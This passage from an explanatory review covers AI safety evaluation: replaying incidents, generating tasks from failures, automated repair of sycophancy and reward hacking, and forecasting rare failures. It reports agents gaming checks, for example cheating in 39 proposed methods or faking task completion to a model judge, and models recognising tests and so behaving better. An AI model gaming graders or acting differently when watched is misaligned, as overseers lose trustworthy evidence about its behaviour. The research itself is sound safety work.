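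OpenAI paused access to the model, built evaluations from such incidents, retrained the model, added monitoring and restored limited access. It reports that better results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in use, but gives no figures. It also replayed a small set of the original situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. Because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction, the replays did not always produce the same behaviour, so each incident needs several reruns with and without the safeguards.

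Most failures in a large record never become known incidents. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to look for signs of them in users' responses. For example, a user who writes "I told you not to change that file" has in effect flagged the previous step. Failures that users don't notice won't show up in their responses.

### New tasks from failed attempts

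WebRL, a 2024 system for training agents that use websites, created new training tasks from those the agent had failed. *AutoGLM* (2024) describes how it rewrote the failed tasks' instructions to make them simpler or more complicated. A critic, a network that estimates how well the agent will do, filtered the new instructions before the next phase of training. The new tasks had no prewritten checks, so a second model judged whether the agent had completed them. *WebSynthesis* (2025) reports that agents trained this way matched or surpassed GPT-4 on some benchmarks.

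*SEAgent* (2025) creates new tasks by analysing the agent's earlier attempts, including successful ones. After the agent has added a rectangle in a drawing program, the next task might be to add a green rectangle, or a red one with 50% transparency. These tasks extend what the agent can do but do not necessarily target its failures.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) distinguishes systems that write new tasks from those that change how often the agent practises existing ones. DART-GUI runs a task less often once the agent usually passes it, and MobileRL does the same for tasks that have earned no reward for several rounds. Both apply the reasoning behind the learnability score, and both can keep the tasks' original checks.

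A rewritten task needs a new check. For example, if an agent fails to find the cheapest red lamp in an online shop, the system might change the task to finding the cheapest one that can arrive by Friday. The old check, which looks for one particular lamp, may then reject the right answer. If a language model judges the result instead, the agent may learn to produce screens that make the task look complete when it isn't. Changing how often existing tasks appear is therefore safer if the record already contains enough useful failures. Otherwise, new tasks are worth the extra checking.

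### Repairing a named failure

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents a system that starts from a single bad response, which may be the only example of a failure a tester has. The system proposes hypotheses about what kind of request causes the failure, each at most two changes away from an earlier one. For each hypothesis, it generates 20 harmful requests and 20 harmless counterparts. The counterparts help prevent the excess caution that training on harmful requests alone can cause. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, the counterparts are conversations in which the user is right.

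A3 keeps some hypotheses entirely out of training. On these, the retrained version of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, wrongly gave in to the user in 5.3% of cases and wrongly resisted a correct user in 1.1%. On a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68% but was still 42%. A tester who looked only at A3's own scenarios would therefore think the problem had almost disappeared. Training a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the settings chosen for Qwen caused serious forgetting, cutting its accuracy on a general knowledge benchmark from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this by using 85% ordinary material, but sycophancy then fell by only a little over two percentage points.

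Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave the whole repair to AI agents. Five copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on each of ten failures in small open models. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the results. For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

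$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is measured), 82% for deception, 67% for jailbreaks and 26% for sycophancy. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability in mathematics, knowledge or following instructions.

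Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten of these. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. A tester should therefore describe a failure with several different sets of scenarios before training on any of them. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The method also can't start until someone has named the failure and built a measure of it.

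### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A model that answers billions of requests will meet requests far riskier than any in a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues forecast how much riskier. For each request x, they define the elicitation probability p(x) as the chance that a randomly sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that gets a safe answer 999 times in 1,000 has a p of 0.001, so it carries information even if the tester never sees the failure. They convert each p to a score

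$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share S of requests that score above ψ follows a straight line at the top end:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score to expect from the riskiest of n requests:

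$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

So −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the line passes through a p of 0.01% for the riskiest request in 100 and 0.1% for the riskiest in 1,000 (the numbers are invented). −ln p has then fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, and it should fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of requests | −ln p of the riskiest | p of the riskiest |
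|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The total risk can be high even if no single request is very risky. With 10,000 requests that each have a 0.01% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when forecasting for 90,000 requests from 900. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than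 overestimating it, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

Most of these tests calculated the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 responses per request and counted any that contained a telltale word. The average error there was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right about whether the highest p would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

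The forecasts depend on ten data points and assume that future requests resemble the tested ones. People who adapt their requests to get around a refusal break that assumption. The largest forecasts reached only about 1,000 times the size of the test, far short of billions of requests. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* adds that the pattern may reflect differences between requests more than variation in a model's responses to one situation. A tester who wants to know how often an agent will fail in one rebuilt incident therefore needs another method.

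*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance weights to estimate how often a model gives rare unsafe responses. The method alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that misbehaves more often, samples responses from that version, and weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Token probabilities are suitable for computing these weights because each weight applies to one exact response, not to an action that could be worded in many ways.

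### When the agent recognises the test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 documentation, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the testing organisation Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in the model. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think its tests provided much evidence.

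Building tests from recorded use is the best available way to make them harder for a model to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own earlier runs as real use or tests. It labelled 99% to 100% of the runs from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It had reasoned about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of runs in the two groups of alignment evaluations, and in about 0.1% of both real and simulated conversations.

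These figures do not rule out awareness that the model never states. They also come from chat, where the scenario is mostly text. An agent with tools has more chances to notice that an account is empty or a server never changes. For rebuilt incidents, the tester can ask the model the same classification question about real and rebuilt runs, and repair the scenario if the rates differ.

### When the grader is wrong

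A grader's mistakes matter most when failures are rare, because false alarms can outnumber real failures, as they do with failure detectors for robots. A grader that makes the same mistakes before and after the agent is retrained can still reveal a change, which is one reason Williams and colleagues kept their grader fixed. People can also review a sample of the flagged replies, and a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many failures the grader missed.

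Training against the grader is riskier than measuring with it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues reply that they use an objective benchmark to decide whether their repairs work, but language models score some of their benchmarks. Their stronger defence is the variety of their tests, which combined fixed rules, model judges and scored multi-turn conversations. They then checked the repaired models with a separate audit that had played no part in choosing the methods, and the models did better on almost every failure.

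### When the test becomes training material

Once an agent has trained on a published test, a high score may mean only that it has learned the test. This can happen even if no questions were copied. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 26 the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was included in the reported results.

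Hidden tests help, but they also lose value with reuse. Chen and colleagues used scores on the hidden benchmark to choose methods for their final audit, so for that comparison they treat the benchmark as validation data and only the audit as a test. Recorded use has an advantage here because new conversations arrive every day. A tester can train an agent on failures from one month and test it on conversations from the next, if they keep near-copies of the training cases out of the test set. There are too few incidents to split by month, so testers have to exclude some kinds of incident from training altogether.
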